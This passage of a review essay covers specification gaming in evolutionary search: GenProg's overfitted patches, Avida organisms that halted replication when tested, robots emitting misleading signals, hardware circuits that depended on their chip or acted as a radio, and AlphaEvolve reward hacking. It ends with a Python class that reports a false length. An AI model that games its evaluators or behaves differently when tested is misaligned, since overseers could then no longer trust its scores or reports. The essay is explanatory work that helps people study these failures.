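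The six assignments were tiny tasks, such as finding the median of three numbers, and each had two independent test suites. The course instructor wrote one from the specification, and a tool generated most of the other from a model solution. GenProg used only the instructor's tests, and it found at least one patch for 466 of 778 faulty programs. By definition, these patches passed all the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the tests in the other suite, and the mean was 68.7%. This is *overfitting*, in which a patch suits the particular tests used to produce it but fails to carry over to others of the same kind.

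Patches got worse when GenProg had fewer of the instructor's tests to work from. They overfitted much more when the generated tests guided the search and the instructor's tests were held out, even though the generated tests had been built to exercise every branch of the model solution. Programs that already passed most tests gained little, because a patch was about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

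The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. This is not very surprising, because the students never saw the instructor's tests and their grades depended on how many their programs passed. After each submission, they learned how many tests there were and how many their program had passed, which is close to the information that GenProg's fitness function supplies. The setting allowed a fair comparison between people and tools, but the instructor's versions of the programs were between 13 and 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large software.

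Before 2015, researchers seldom checked whether patches were correct. They mostly counted the patches that passed every test, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). Later work generated extra test inputs to filter out incorrect patches, or trained models to predict which patches were correct.

### The GenProg authors' defence

In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's four creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) accept that tests describe a program only partly, and that some program will always pass them without doing what its developers want. They defend using tests because real projects have them, whereas formal specifications are rare.

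They also think the field has become too strict in treating the developer's fix as the standard. Their example is a denial-of-service bug in OpenLDAP, a directory server. GenProg removed a faulty loop, and removing it had the side effect of limiting the server to request tags up to 127. The developers' fix has no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. This is a fair objection to marking a patch wrong because its text differs, but it is weaker against Qi and colleagues, who had a failing test for each patch they rejected.

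Their other argument is that deleting functionality can be acceptable. In a simulation of a web server under attack, GenProg closed a security hole in a PHP function but disabled the function's ability to replace single characters in text. When the team replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share with different results was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Losing that ability may be acceptable if the hole is serious and no engineer is on duty. The libtiff patches show the limit of this argument, because they deleted a safeguard, and ordinary traffic would not have revealed that it was missing.

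### Patches written by language models

A language model can write new code, while GenProg could only delete and rearrange statements already in the program, so one reason for GenProg's poor results no longer applies. However, Le Goues and colleagues note that tests are still used to judge patches, even those that recent machine-learning systems write in response to bug reports, and they describe this as the de facto standard in the field. With a much larger range of possible edits, a model can produce more correct patches than GenProg could, and presumably more incorrect ones that pass the tests.

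Based on informal conversations with developers in industry, the retrospective reports that they used to have little patience with tools that were sometimes wrong, but now seem readier to take a slightly incorrect suggestion from a tool like ChatGPT and fix it. It also cites a 2024 study in which developers who received a correct suggested patch were far more likely to debug successfully than those who had only the tests. An overfitted patch lowered their chances, but by less than a correct patch raised them.

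Given those figures, an imperfect tool can be worth having if enough of its patches are correct and a developer reads them. Le Goues and colleagues expect that training in how to assess patches will become more important. Reading every patch is much less practical in program evolution, where a language model writes the mutations and the search may score thousands of programs before anyone looks at one.

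## Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested

GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, a fault that its first user would notice. A program that behaves differently during testing than afterwards is harder to catch. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, accidentally evolved such programs in Avida, an artificial-life platform whose populations start from a single self-copying program.

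### How organisms in Avida earn processor time

A genome in Avida is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The organism's simulated processor runs them in order unless an instruction makes it jump to another part of the loop. Some instructions copy the genome into an offspring. Mutations are occasional errors in this copying.

The organisms compete for units of processor time, and running an instruction uses up one unit. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes two ways to get them. Every organism receives a basic allowance proportional to its genome length, and it can gain more by performing tasks. In a task, the organism reads in 32-bit strings and outputs the result of a logical operation on them. If all 32 bits of the output are correct, Avida speeds up the organism's processor.

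The 2003 experiment rewarded nine tasks. One of the easiest, NOT, turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, and performing it doubled the speed of an organism's processor. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions at which two strings agree, and performing it multiplied the speed by 32. An organism could earn each reward only once in its lifetime, and the rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine tasks ran $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

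Lenski and his co-authors calculate an organism's expected rate of replication, its fitness, as

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{\text{genome length}}{\text{processor time used in one life cycle}}\times\text{product of task rewards}$$

The formula describes how fast an organism will multiply, but Avida does not use it to choose parents. A mutation can raise fitness by making copying more efficient or by adding a task.

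Of the 50 populations in the main experiment, 23 evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues traced one of these from its ancestor to the first organism that performed the task, and found 111 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. According to Discover magazine (2005), no population evolved EQU when the researchers removed the rewards for easier tasks.

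### A test that removed the faster mutants

Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. Fast replication helps, and so does robustness, meaning that most mutations do the genome little harm. In Avida experiments that Caltech described, slower but apparently more robust organisms won when the mutation rate was high. To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from improving.

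Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account of what he did. After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest. If this had worked, a lineage like the one that led to EQU could have kept its neutral and harmful steps but none of its 45 improvements.

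Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise, which confused Ofria. He eventually found that his test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, whereas the inputs in the normal environment were random. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. Because these mutants did not replicate faster than their parents during the test, they passed it and returned to the population, where they did replicate faster.

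Lehman and colleagues don't describe the code that did this, but it could have been very simple. Suppose a mutation makes a program jump past its copying instructions whenever eight particular bits of the input match those in the test. Random inputs trigger this jump only once in 256 times, so it does little harm in the population, and the program's descendants inherit it. If one of them later acquires a useful task, it still passes the test because it halts before the system can measure its new speed. The jump gives no advantage when it first appears and only has to survive until a useful mutation occurs in the same lineage. This is plausible because many of the steps towards EQU were neutral.

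Ofria had unintentionally set up two conflicting selection pressures. A mutant had to replicate slowly in the test to stay in the population, and quickly outside the test to spread. An organism that replicated at the same rate in both places could meet only one of these demands, so the experiment selected for organisms that replicated more slowly when tested.

This behaviour required no foresight. The system deleted mutants that responded wrongly to the numbers, and no mutant could remember earlier tests or anticipate the next one. Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms were in effect "playing dead" in front of a predator. This describes the result well, but the program needed only a branch that depended on the numbers it read. Nothing in the account suggests that the program represented the test as a test. Whether language models do so is the harder question about their evaluation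 awareness.

### Performing a task half of the time

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because the organisms began to use the randomness to perform their rewarded tasks only some of the time. A mutant that happened to perform a new task during the test replicated faster and was eliminated, but one that happened not to perform it passed and could perform it later in the population.

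A small calculation shows why this pays. It is an illustration and not a model of Ofria's runs. Suppose that a mutant performs a new task with probability $q$ on any occasion, and that its parent never performs it. The mutant passes the test with probability $1-q$. If it passes, the task later speeds up its replication in proportion to $q$, by $bq$ for some constant $b$. Its expected gain is

$$G(q)=b\,q(1-q)$$

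The gain is zero at $q=0$, where the mutant never performs the task, and at $q=1$, where it never passes the test. It is highest at $q=0.5$, where the slope, $b(1-2q)$, is zero, so a mutant does best by performing the task half of the time, for a gain of $0.25b$. A mutant that performs it 10% or 90% of the time has an expected gain of only $0.09b$. Lehman and colleagues' example is also an organism that performs a task half of the time.

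Repeating the test would reduce the gain but not remove it. If a mutant has to pass $n$ independent tests, its expected gain is $b\,q(1-q)^n$, which is highest at $q=1/(n+1)$. With nine tests, the best mutant performs the task one time in ten, and its expected gain is still about $0.04b$. The formula probably understates the problem in one respect. Ofria's system paused only for mutations, so exact copies of a successful mutant could multiply without being tested again, which would tend to favour values of $q$ above a half.

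He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism cannot evade this rule by behaving differently in a separate test, because the rule is applied to the same replication rate that would have given it an advantage. The method suits a simulation, where a fast replicator does no damage before the system deletes it, but it is much less suitable when a candidate could cause harm the first time it runs outside the test.

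Ofria had told the story long before the collection appeared, and Discover introduced it in 2005 with a comparison to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Lehman and colleagues don't report how many runs he made, how quickly the organisms began to halt in the test or how much their replication rates rose. The experiment shows that selection can produce test-dependent behaviour in very simple programs, but not how often this would happen under other conditions.

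### Networks that scored well without learning

A regular pattern in a test can also help candidates that have only one way of behaving. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. Their simulated animals decided whether to eat each of a series of items, receiving a reward signal for eating food and a punishment signal for eating poison. Evolution determined the wiring of each animal's network, but some connections could change strength during its life, so the network could learn which items to avoid. The experimenters randomly reassigned which items were poisonous, because otherwise evolution could have built the answers into the genome.

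Before the researchers corrected the design, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons. According to Lehman and colleagues, these networks ignored even most of their sensory input, yet seemed to learn which items were poisonous. This happened because the items always alternated between food and poison. A network could do well by reversing its most recent outcome, eating one item and refusing the next, without any information about what the items were.

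The evidence for this shortcut came from the structure of the networks, because a network that ignores an item cannot have learned whether the item is poisonous. Good scores would not have revealed the shortcut.

The published experiment presented items in random order. Each animal lived for three years, and each year had a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day the animal saw that season's four items, two nutritious and two poisonous. A perfect animal scored 1, and one that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5. An animal that simply alternated between eating and refusing would also average 0.5. The networks that evolved under these conditions did learn. Ellefsen and colleagues report a median score of 0.78 when they selected for performance alone, and 0.94 when they also selected for fewer connections.

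Unlike Ofria's organisms, these networks would have behaved the same way anywhere. Their alternation looked like learning only because of the order of the items. Randomizing the order solved the problem because alternating then gave no advantage. Random inputs only partly solved Ofria's problem, because his organisms could still gain by replicating slowly in the test and quickly outside it.

### Robots that misled their competitors

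Ofria's system penalised organisms that replicated quickly when tested, so selection favoured organisms that hid their speed. Researchers in Lausanne found a similar pressure to hide information among robots that competed for food and emitted light that other robots could see.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots in groups of ten. The arena was three metres square, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, from the shade of the paper underneath. In a one-minute trial of 1,200 steps, a robot gained a point for every step it spent at the food and lost a point for every step at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the others, without losing points. Only eight robots could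 feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

The experimenters varied whether the ten robots in a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best groups. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 1,000 robots for 500 generations.

Honest signals evolved when the robots were identical and selection favoured the best groups. In 12 of the 20 populations, the robots tended to light up near the food, and others approached the light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those populations the robots avoided blue light. Two of the other three combinations also produced signals that improved foraging.

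The exception was the combination with the most competition, in which unrelated robots were selected as individuals. In all 20 of these populations, the robots tended to light up far from the food, but in 17 they still tended to approach blue light. The groups foraged less well than control groups whose lights the experimenters had disabled.

Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. The first robots lit up at random, and once robots could find the food they gathered there. Blue light was then more common near the food, so selection favoured robots that approached it. After that, a robot could reduce the competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else. A separate experiment supports the first part of this explanation: robots that had to light up at random did evolve an attraction to blue.

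Lehman and colleagues write that in some cases robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competitors then evolved to show blue at the poison. This signal is misleading only if other robots treat blue as a sign of food. In the cooperative populations that avoided blue light, the same behaviour was an honest warning.

### Concealment that stayed incomplete

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined the competitive case more closely and measured how much the blue light gave away. At each step, until a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its field of view from the most blue light to the least and noted which rank contained the food. If $p_1,\dots,p_4$ are the fractions of steps at which the food was in each rank, the information is

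$$I=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln p_k,\qquad H_{\max}=\ln 4$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. $I$ is 0 if a robot can infer nothing from blue light about where the food is, and 1 if it can always infer the direction.

Information rose quickly as the robots learned to find food, and peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. Information is 0.12, for example, if the food lies in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time. It then fell steeply until generation 46, as the robots evolved to light up less, especially near the food. Information stayed significantly higher in a comparison experiment where the robots had to switch their lights on at random half of the time.

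But the robots never stopped lighting up near the food altogether. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up there, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time they were near it. Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that the selection pressure weakened. When blue light is a good guide to food, it strongly attracts other robots, so a robot that lights up at the food soon draws others there. As more robots stop lighting up near the food, blue light becomes a poorer guide and the others respond to it less, so lighting up there becomes less of a disadvantage.

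The measurements support this explanation only modestly. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when the robots were more attracted to blue, but the rank correlation averaged just 0.13 and was significant in only 11 of the 20 populations. Mutation also contributed. When the experimenters cut mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold for the second half of the run, robots lit up near the food a third less often. But the light was no less informative, because more of the robots were now at the food.

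Lehman and colleagues add that some competitive robots kept lighting up after finding food but drove behind the food source, where the others could not see the light. They cite a personal communication for this, so the evidence is weaker than for the published results.

Competition seems to have mattered more than the lights themselves. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes an experiment by Markus Waibel, Floreano and Keller in which robots collected tokens. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens that each could move alone, which was best for their own scores. Related robots cooperated to push the large ones, even when this lowered their own scores.

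The misleading signals in the 2007 study count as deception in a functional sense, because they changed other robots' behaviour in a way that helped the sender and harmed the receivers. The controllers that produced them were too simple to hold a belief about what another robot thinks. Each had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs by 30 connections, with no internal neurons. The only memory was a trace of recent contact with food or poison, which faded to about a third of its strength within a second.

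*After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, concludes from these robots that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity. It recommends comparing animals by how complex their deception is, or how far it carries over to other contexts, because the presence of deception alone reveals little. Ofria's first organisms would rank low by these measures, since their response depended on one fixed set of numbers.

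## Evolved circuits that depended on one chip in one laboratory

Ofria's first organisms depended on the numbers his test supplied. A circuit tested on real hardware can depend on much more, such as room temperature and tiny manufacturing differences between parts of a chip. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. It performed its task, but he could not fully explain how, and it worked less well when he heated it or moved it to another part of the chip.

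### Telling two tones apart without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), a paper for a 1996 conference, describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing bits to its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical function and pass signals on. The genome was the 1,800 bits that configured these hundred cells. No setting could damage the chip, so the evolutionary algorithm could try any genome.

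The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, which repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. An engineer would normally time them with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, so even the faster tone's cycle was more than 20,000 times as long as that delay.

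The search kept a population of 50. For each genome, the computer configured the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each burst $t$ to give a reading $i_t$. If $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

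This rewards a large difference between the outputs for the two tones, whichever tone gives the higher voltage. Thompson first set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ to 1. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored a little above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He then adjusted the constants to slightly different values so that copying scored nothing.

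Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 tests come to about two weeks. By generation 3,500 the best circuit's output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson continued to generation 5,000 and analysed that generation's best circuit.

### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson traced every path to the output and found that about half of the cells and wires were on none of them. A program then fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and undid the change whenever performance fell. The circuit turned out to use only 32 cells. A few of these had no path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when they were held constant. Thompson suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the chip's power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

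Thompson reported that fixing these unconnected cells had varying effects, although popular accounts often say that the circuit stopped working without them. Fixing one in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit even though that cell's own output went nowhere. Two signals that the circuit did use also passed through this cell, which may be why it mattered so much.

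Such effects are possible because logic gates are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. Digital designers use a clock or similar constraints to give each gate time to settle at 0 or 1, so they can ignore what happens in between. Thompson imposed no such constraints, and his circuit was full of feedback loops. Selection depended only on the output voltage, so an electrical side effect that improved the output was as useful as correct logic.

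### Heat, cold and a new position

During evolution the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. It also had some margin for error, since its output was steady for any tone above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit still gave the right output most of the time, but the output for the higher tone kept dropping briefly to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the lower tone kept jumping briefly to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

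When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, so it did depend somewhat on the particular piece of silicon. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance.

A more recent evolved circuit failed more severely when moved to other chips. Xilinx stopped making Thompson's chip, and other manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret, which largely stopped this kind of research for two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a cheap modern chip whose format others had reverse-engineered. They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. It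 gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to zero.

The chips were fairly similar. A simple hand-made oscillator ran at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz on all four, a spread of about 6%. However, the evolved oscillator was poor even on its own chip. Its frequency strayed by up to 100 Hz there, and its pulses were unevenly spaced. The fitness function counted pulses over one second without measuring the gaps between them, so uneven pulses scored as well as even ones.

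### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell evolved circuits from separate transistors. He built a board of computer-controlled switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement, and used it with ten transistors to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator. He provided no capacitors, which conventional oscillators use for timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the results.

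Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded any output signal, even noise. For average frequencies $f$ above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

$$F=a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the average amplitude, $k$ is a constant, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only $a$, so that it would get no credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

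Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably; their output was a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and this signal was steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

The radio did exploit a loophole. Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, but the formula doesn't depend on where the signal comes from. The 60 Hz limit excluded one outside source, the mains, but didn't exclude the computers.

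Even the real oscillators depended on their particular components and surroundings. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. Reloading them from the computer made them work again, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while Layzell had an oscilloscope attached to observe them, because it gave them an electrical path to ground.

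Bird and Layzell regard the radio as an achievement because evolution built a sensor that nobody had planned. They argue that a simulation could not have done this, since its programmer must decide in advance which outside signals exist and how they affect the circuit. Their argument also implies a safety risk, because a circuit tested on a laboratory bench may come to depend on anything physical that reaches it, whereas evolution in a simulation can exploit only what the program contains, including its faults.

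### A good score and an incomplete explanation

Thompson wanted a circuit that told two tones apart, and he got one, so his tone detector was not a case of reward hacking. A better scoring formula would not have changed much, because the formula was sound and the test conditions were narrow. AI safety researchers call the general problem distributional shift, in which a system operates under conditions unlike those it was trained in.

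It is also difficult to work out in advance which conditions matter. Thompson explains that engineers usually make a system understandable by dividing it into parts, restricting how the parts can interact, and repeating this at each level of the design. A diagram of the parts then explains most of what the system does. Evolution does not follow this method. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, recommend judging an evolving circuit as a black box, by what it does rather than how, because this leaves the search free to find new designs. But a design can then meet its specification without anyone knowing why. Sekanina (2005), in a thesis on the evolutionary design of computing systems, treats this lack of understanding as the general case.

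Thompson and Layzell later examined the tone detector more closely. Its output changed only when the input voltage fell, and reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds. But while the input was high, they found no activity in the circuit that might have been measuring the time. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour. Bird and Layzell could only suggest that the timing relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance, which is the unintended ability of parts of a circuit to store a little charge.

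Closer examination still indicated that the unconnected cells adjusted delays in nearby signals, which the timing depended on. It also showed that the circuit's logic returned to the same fixed state every time the input went high, so the circuit was unlikely to run correctly for weeks and then suddenly misbehave, a fault that five-second tests could not have caught. An engineer can therefore rule out some dangers without a complete explanation, but would probably not have thought to test the effect of a soldering iron on the next bench.

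### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson planned to address this problem by varying the test conditions. He would use about ten chips from different batches, hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps, and vary their supply voltages. A candidate circuit's score would depend on how well it worked in all of these conditions.

He pointed out that this need not slow the search, because the chips could run in parallel. That would require extra equipment, but running ten such tests one after another on a single chip would have extended his two weeks of testing to nearly five months. Researchers usually use extra hardware to test more candidates at once, but Whitley and colleagues could not because their chips behaved differently from each other.

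How the scores are combined also matters. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 0.9 on all ten. Both average 0.9, so selection on the average would not favour the reliable circuit. Selection on the lowest score would, because the first circuit's lowest score is 0 and the second's is 0.9.

Thompson developed the approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He warned at the outset that success was not certain, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions. According to Whitley and colleagues, he called his controlled test environment the "Evolvatron". Thompson and Layzell returned to the subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

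A later project at Sussex had some success with a smaller version of the idea. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, a 2020 paper by Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, describes robot controllers evolved on a chip of 256 configurable transistors. In some experiments, the team selected for circuits that worked in several areas of the chip, and succeeded in evolving them. This method addresses differences within a chip, but differences between chips, or between a cold room and a warm one, may be larger.

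Robustness may also make circuits somewhat less efficient, because a circuit that has to work on every chip cannot use a property that only one chip has. Bird and Layzell similarly say that constraints that make circuits easier to understand would remove any advantage of unconventional designs.

### Adding noise to a simulator

Robot researchers do the opposite when they evolve a controller in simulation that then has to work in a real machine. The difference between its behaviour in simulation and in the machine is known as the *reality gap*. Nick Jakobi and his colleagues worked on this problem in the 1990s. Their approach, as Garvie and colleagues applied it, was to base the simulator on measurements of the real robot and add random noise at a realistic level.

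Noise helps because it makes precise details of the simulator unreliable. Suppose a simulated sensor always reads exactly 0.62 at a certain distance from a wall. A controller that evolves to turn at exactly 0.62 will fail on a real robot whose sensor reads 0.60 one moment and 0.65 the next. If the simulated readings vary in the same way, that controller scores badly and selection favours one that tolerates the variation. Too much noise would also be harmful because it would hide information that the real sensor provides.

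Garvie and colleagues measured how fast the robot's wheels turned in response to each motor signal, and how its infrared sensors responded to plain wood at many angles and distances. They then added noise to the simulated motors and sensors to match these measurements. They ran the evolving circuits on the real chip throughout and simulated only the robot and its surroundings. They report that the controllers then transferred "seamlessly" to the physical robot, including for a task in which the robot had to find a target that was not visible from most of the arena.

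The main work was carefully measuring one particular robot in one small arena. Vision was the hardest part and needed a new simulation method, because general methods had worked only for the lowest-resolution cameras. This approach takes much more work than adding random numbers to a sensor reading, and changing the robot's wheels or the wall material would require new measurements.

Adding noise prevents only exploits that need precise conditions. Slightly noisy speed measurements would not have stopped Sims's creatures from growing tall and falling over, because a tall creature falls much the same way every time.

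## Program evolution with language models: AlphaEvolve and systems like it

In *program evolution*, a language model writes the mutations. Unlike GenProg's edits, they can contain any code the model can write. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists applications including data-centre scheduling, simpler circuits for AI chips, matrix multiplication and problems in mathematics. Users of AlphaEvolve and similar systems also report reward hacking, some of which closely resembles the empty lists and deleted answer files seen in program repair.

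### The loop

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list three things an AlphaEvolve user has to supply. The *problem statement* explains the goal in ordinary language. The *initial program* is usually a naive solution. The *evaluation function*, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify, scores every candidate.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), by Gergely Bérczi, gives an example from geometry. AlphaEvolve is allowed to rewrite one part of the program, a function that proposes the centres of some circles. The evaluator rejects malformed output, calculates the radius $r$ that those centres allow, and returns $r$ as the score. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites the function to increase $r$. Nothing in the loop is specific to circles, so a user can move to another problem by writing a different evaluator.

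OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, works in much the same way. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe its loop step by step. A simplified version looks like this:

```
archive = {initial program}
repeat for T iterations:
    parent, examples = sample(archive)
    edit = language_model(objective, parent, examples)
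    child = apply(edit, parent)
    score = evaluate(child)
    cell = position(child)
    if archive[cell] is empty or score > score of archive[cell]:
        archive[cell] = child
return the highest-scoring program in the archive
```

The prompt contains the objective, the whole parent program, and three to five other programs from the archive that score well or differ from the rest. The archive is a grid with code length on one axis and difference from other programs on the other. Each cell holds only the best program of its kind. This quality diversity method, called MAP-Elites, stops one successful design from taking over the search. OpenEvolve also runs several such archives as separate *islands*, which occasionally exchange a few programs.

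*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so whatever the search gains is in the stored programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption on Google's AI chips, reports that only top-ranked correct programs return to the database. "Correct" can only mean that a program passed the evaluator's checks. An AlphaEvolve run may last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so nobody can read more than a few.

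Many AlphaEvolve users ask for a program that searches for an answer rather than for the answer itself. The *kissing number* problem, for example, is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Experienced users at Google DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve did better on it when the candidate was a program that searched for good arrangements within a time limit than when it had to output the positions directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this helps because the language model, which needs a lot of compute, designs a search strategy that then runs many times with little compute. The evolutionary search and the search inside the candidate also optimise the same score, so either can encounter a fault in the evaluator.

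### What changes when a language model writes the mutations

GenProg's only evidence of whether an edit had helped was the score. A language model receives the objective in words and examples of programs that have scored well, and its training data included a great deal of test code. It can therefore often infer how an evaluator works without seeing it.

Giving the language model the problem statement ought to help, since it provides some information about the intended goal. But the model only proposes programs, and the archive keeps them by score. If 99 proposals fit the intended goal and the hundredth scores higher through a loophole, the archive ranks the hundredth as the best program.

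A language model can also exploit loopholes that need several changes at once. To get past a check on a list's length, a program might have to define a new type of list, give it a false length, and return it. None of these changes raises the score alone, so selection could not assemble them one at a time from random edits. A language model can make all three in a single edit.

Language models sometimes exploit tests in ways that look deliberate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many such cases from this year and cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes came with explicit reasoning in the model's chain of thought. Program evolution can produce exploits without deliberation, because a coding mistake that happens to raise the score stays in the archive just as a planned exploit would.

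### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe unrestricted access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and set up more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers logged the experiments, read the messages in a shared support channel, and interviewed the participants after three or four weeks.

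The study produced several published papers and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues don't count the cases, so the rate across the 2,300 experiments is unknown. Their evidence comes from interviews and messages about their own company's system, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate this fault.

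Some problems began with reasonable attempts to help the search. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. Scoring only complete solutions, by their number of cuts, gave no indication of whether the search was moving in the right direction. The participant asked about partial credit for slicing most of the edges, and warned that a 99% solution to this kind of problem can be very different from a complete one. Someone from the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for missed edges.

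How large it has to be is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the search tries to minimise

$$C = h+\lambda u$$

where $h$ is the number of cuts, $u$ is the fraction of edges they miss, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Six cuts that slice every edge cost 6. Five cuts that miss 1% of the edges cost $5+0.01\lambda$, so the incomplete solution wins unless $\lambda$ is more than 100. To exclude solutions that miss only 0.1%, $\lambda$ has to be more than 1,000, and the steeper the penalty, the less help it gives a search that is still far from a complete solution. Paul Layzell faced a similar choice with his oscillators. He gave credit for any output signal, and one result was a radio.

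### A list with a false length

The most striking hack in the study came from a participant who said that AlphaEvolve had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Bäuerle and colleagues don't print the code, but a few lines of Python are enough to show how such a thing can work:

```
class PointList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

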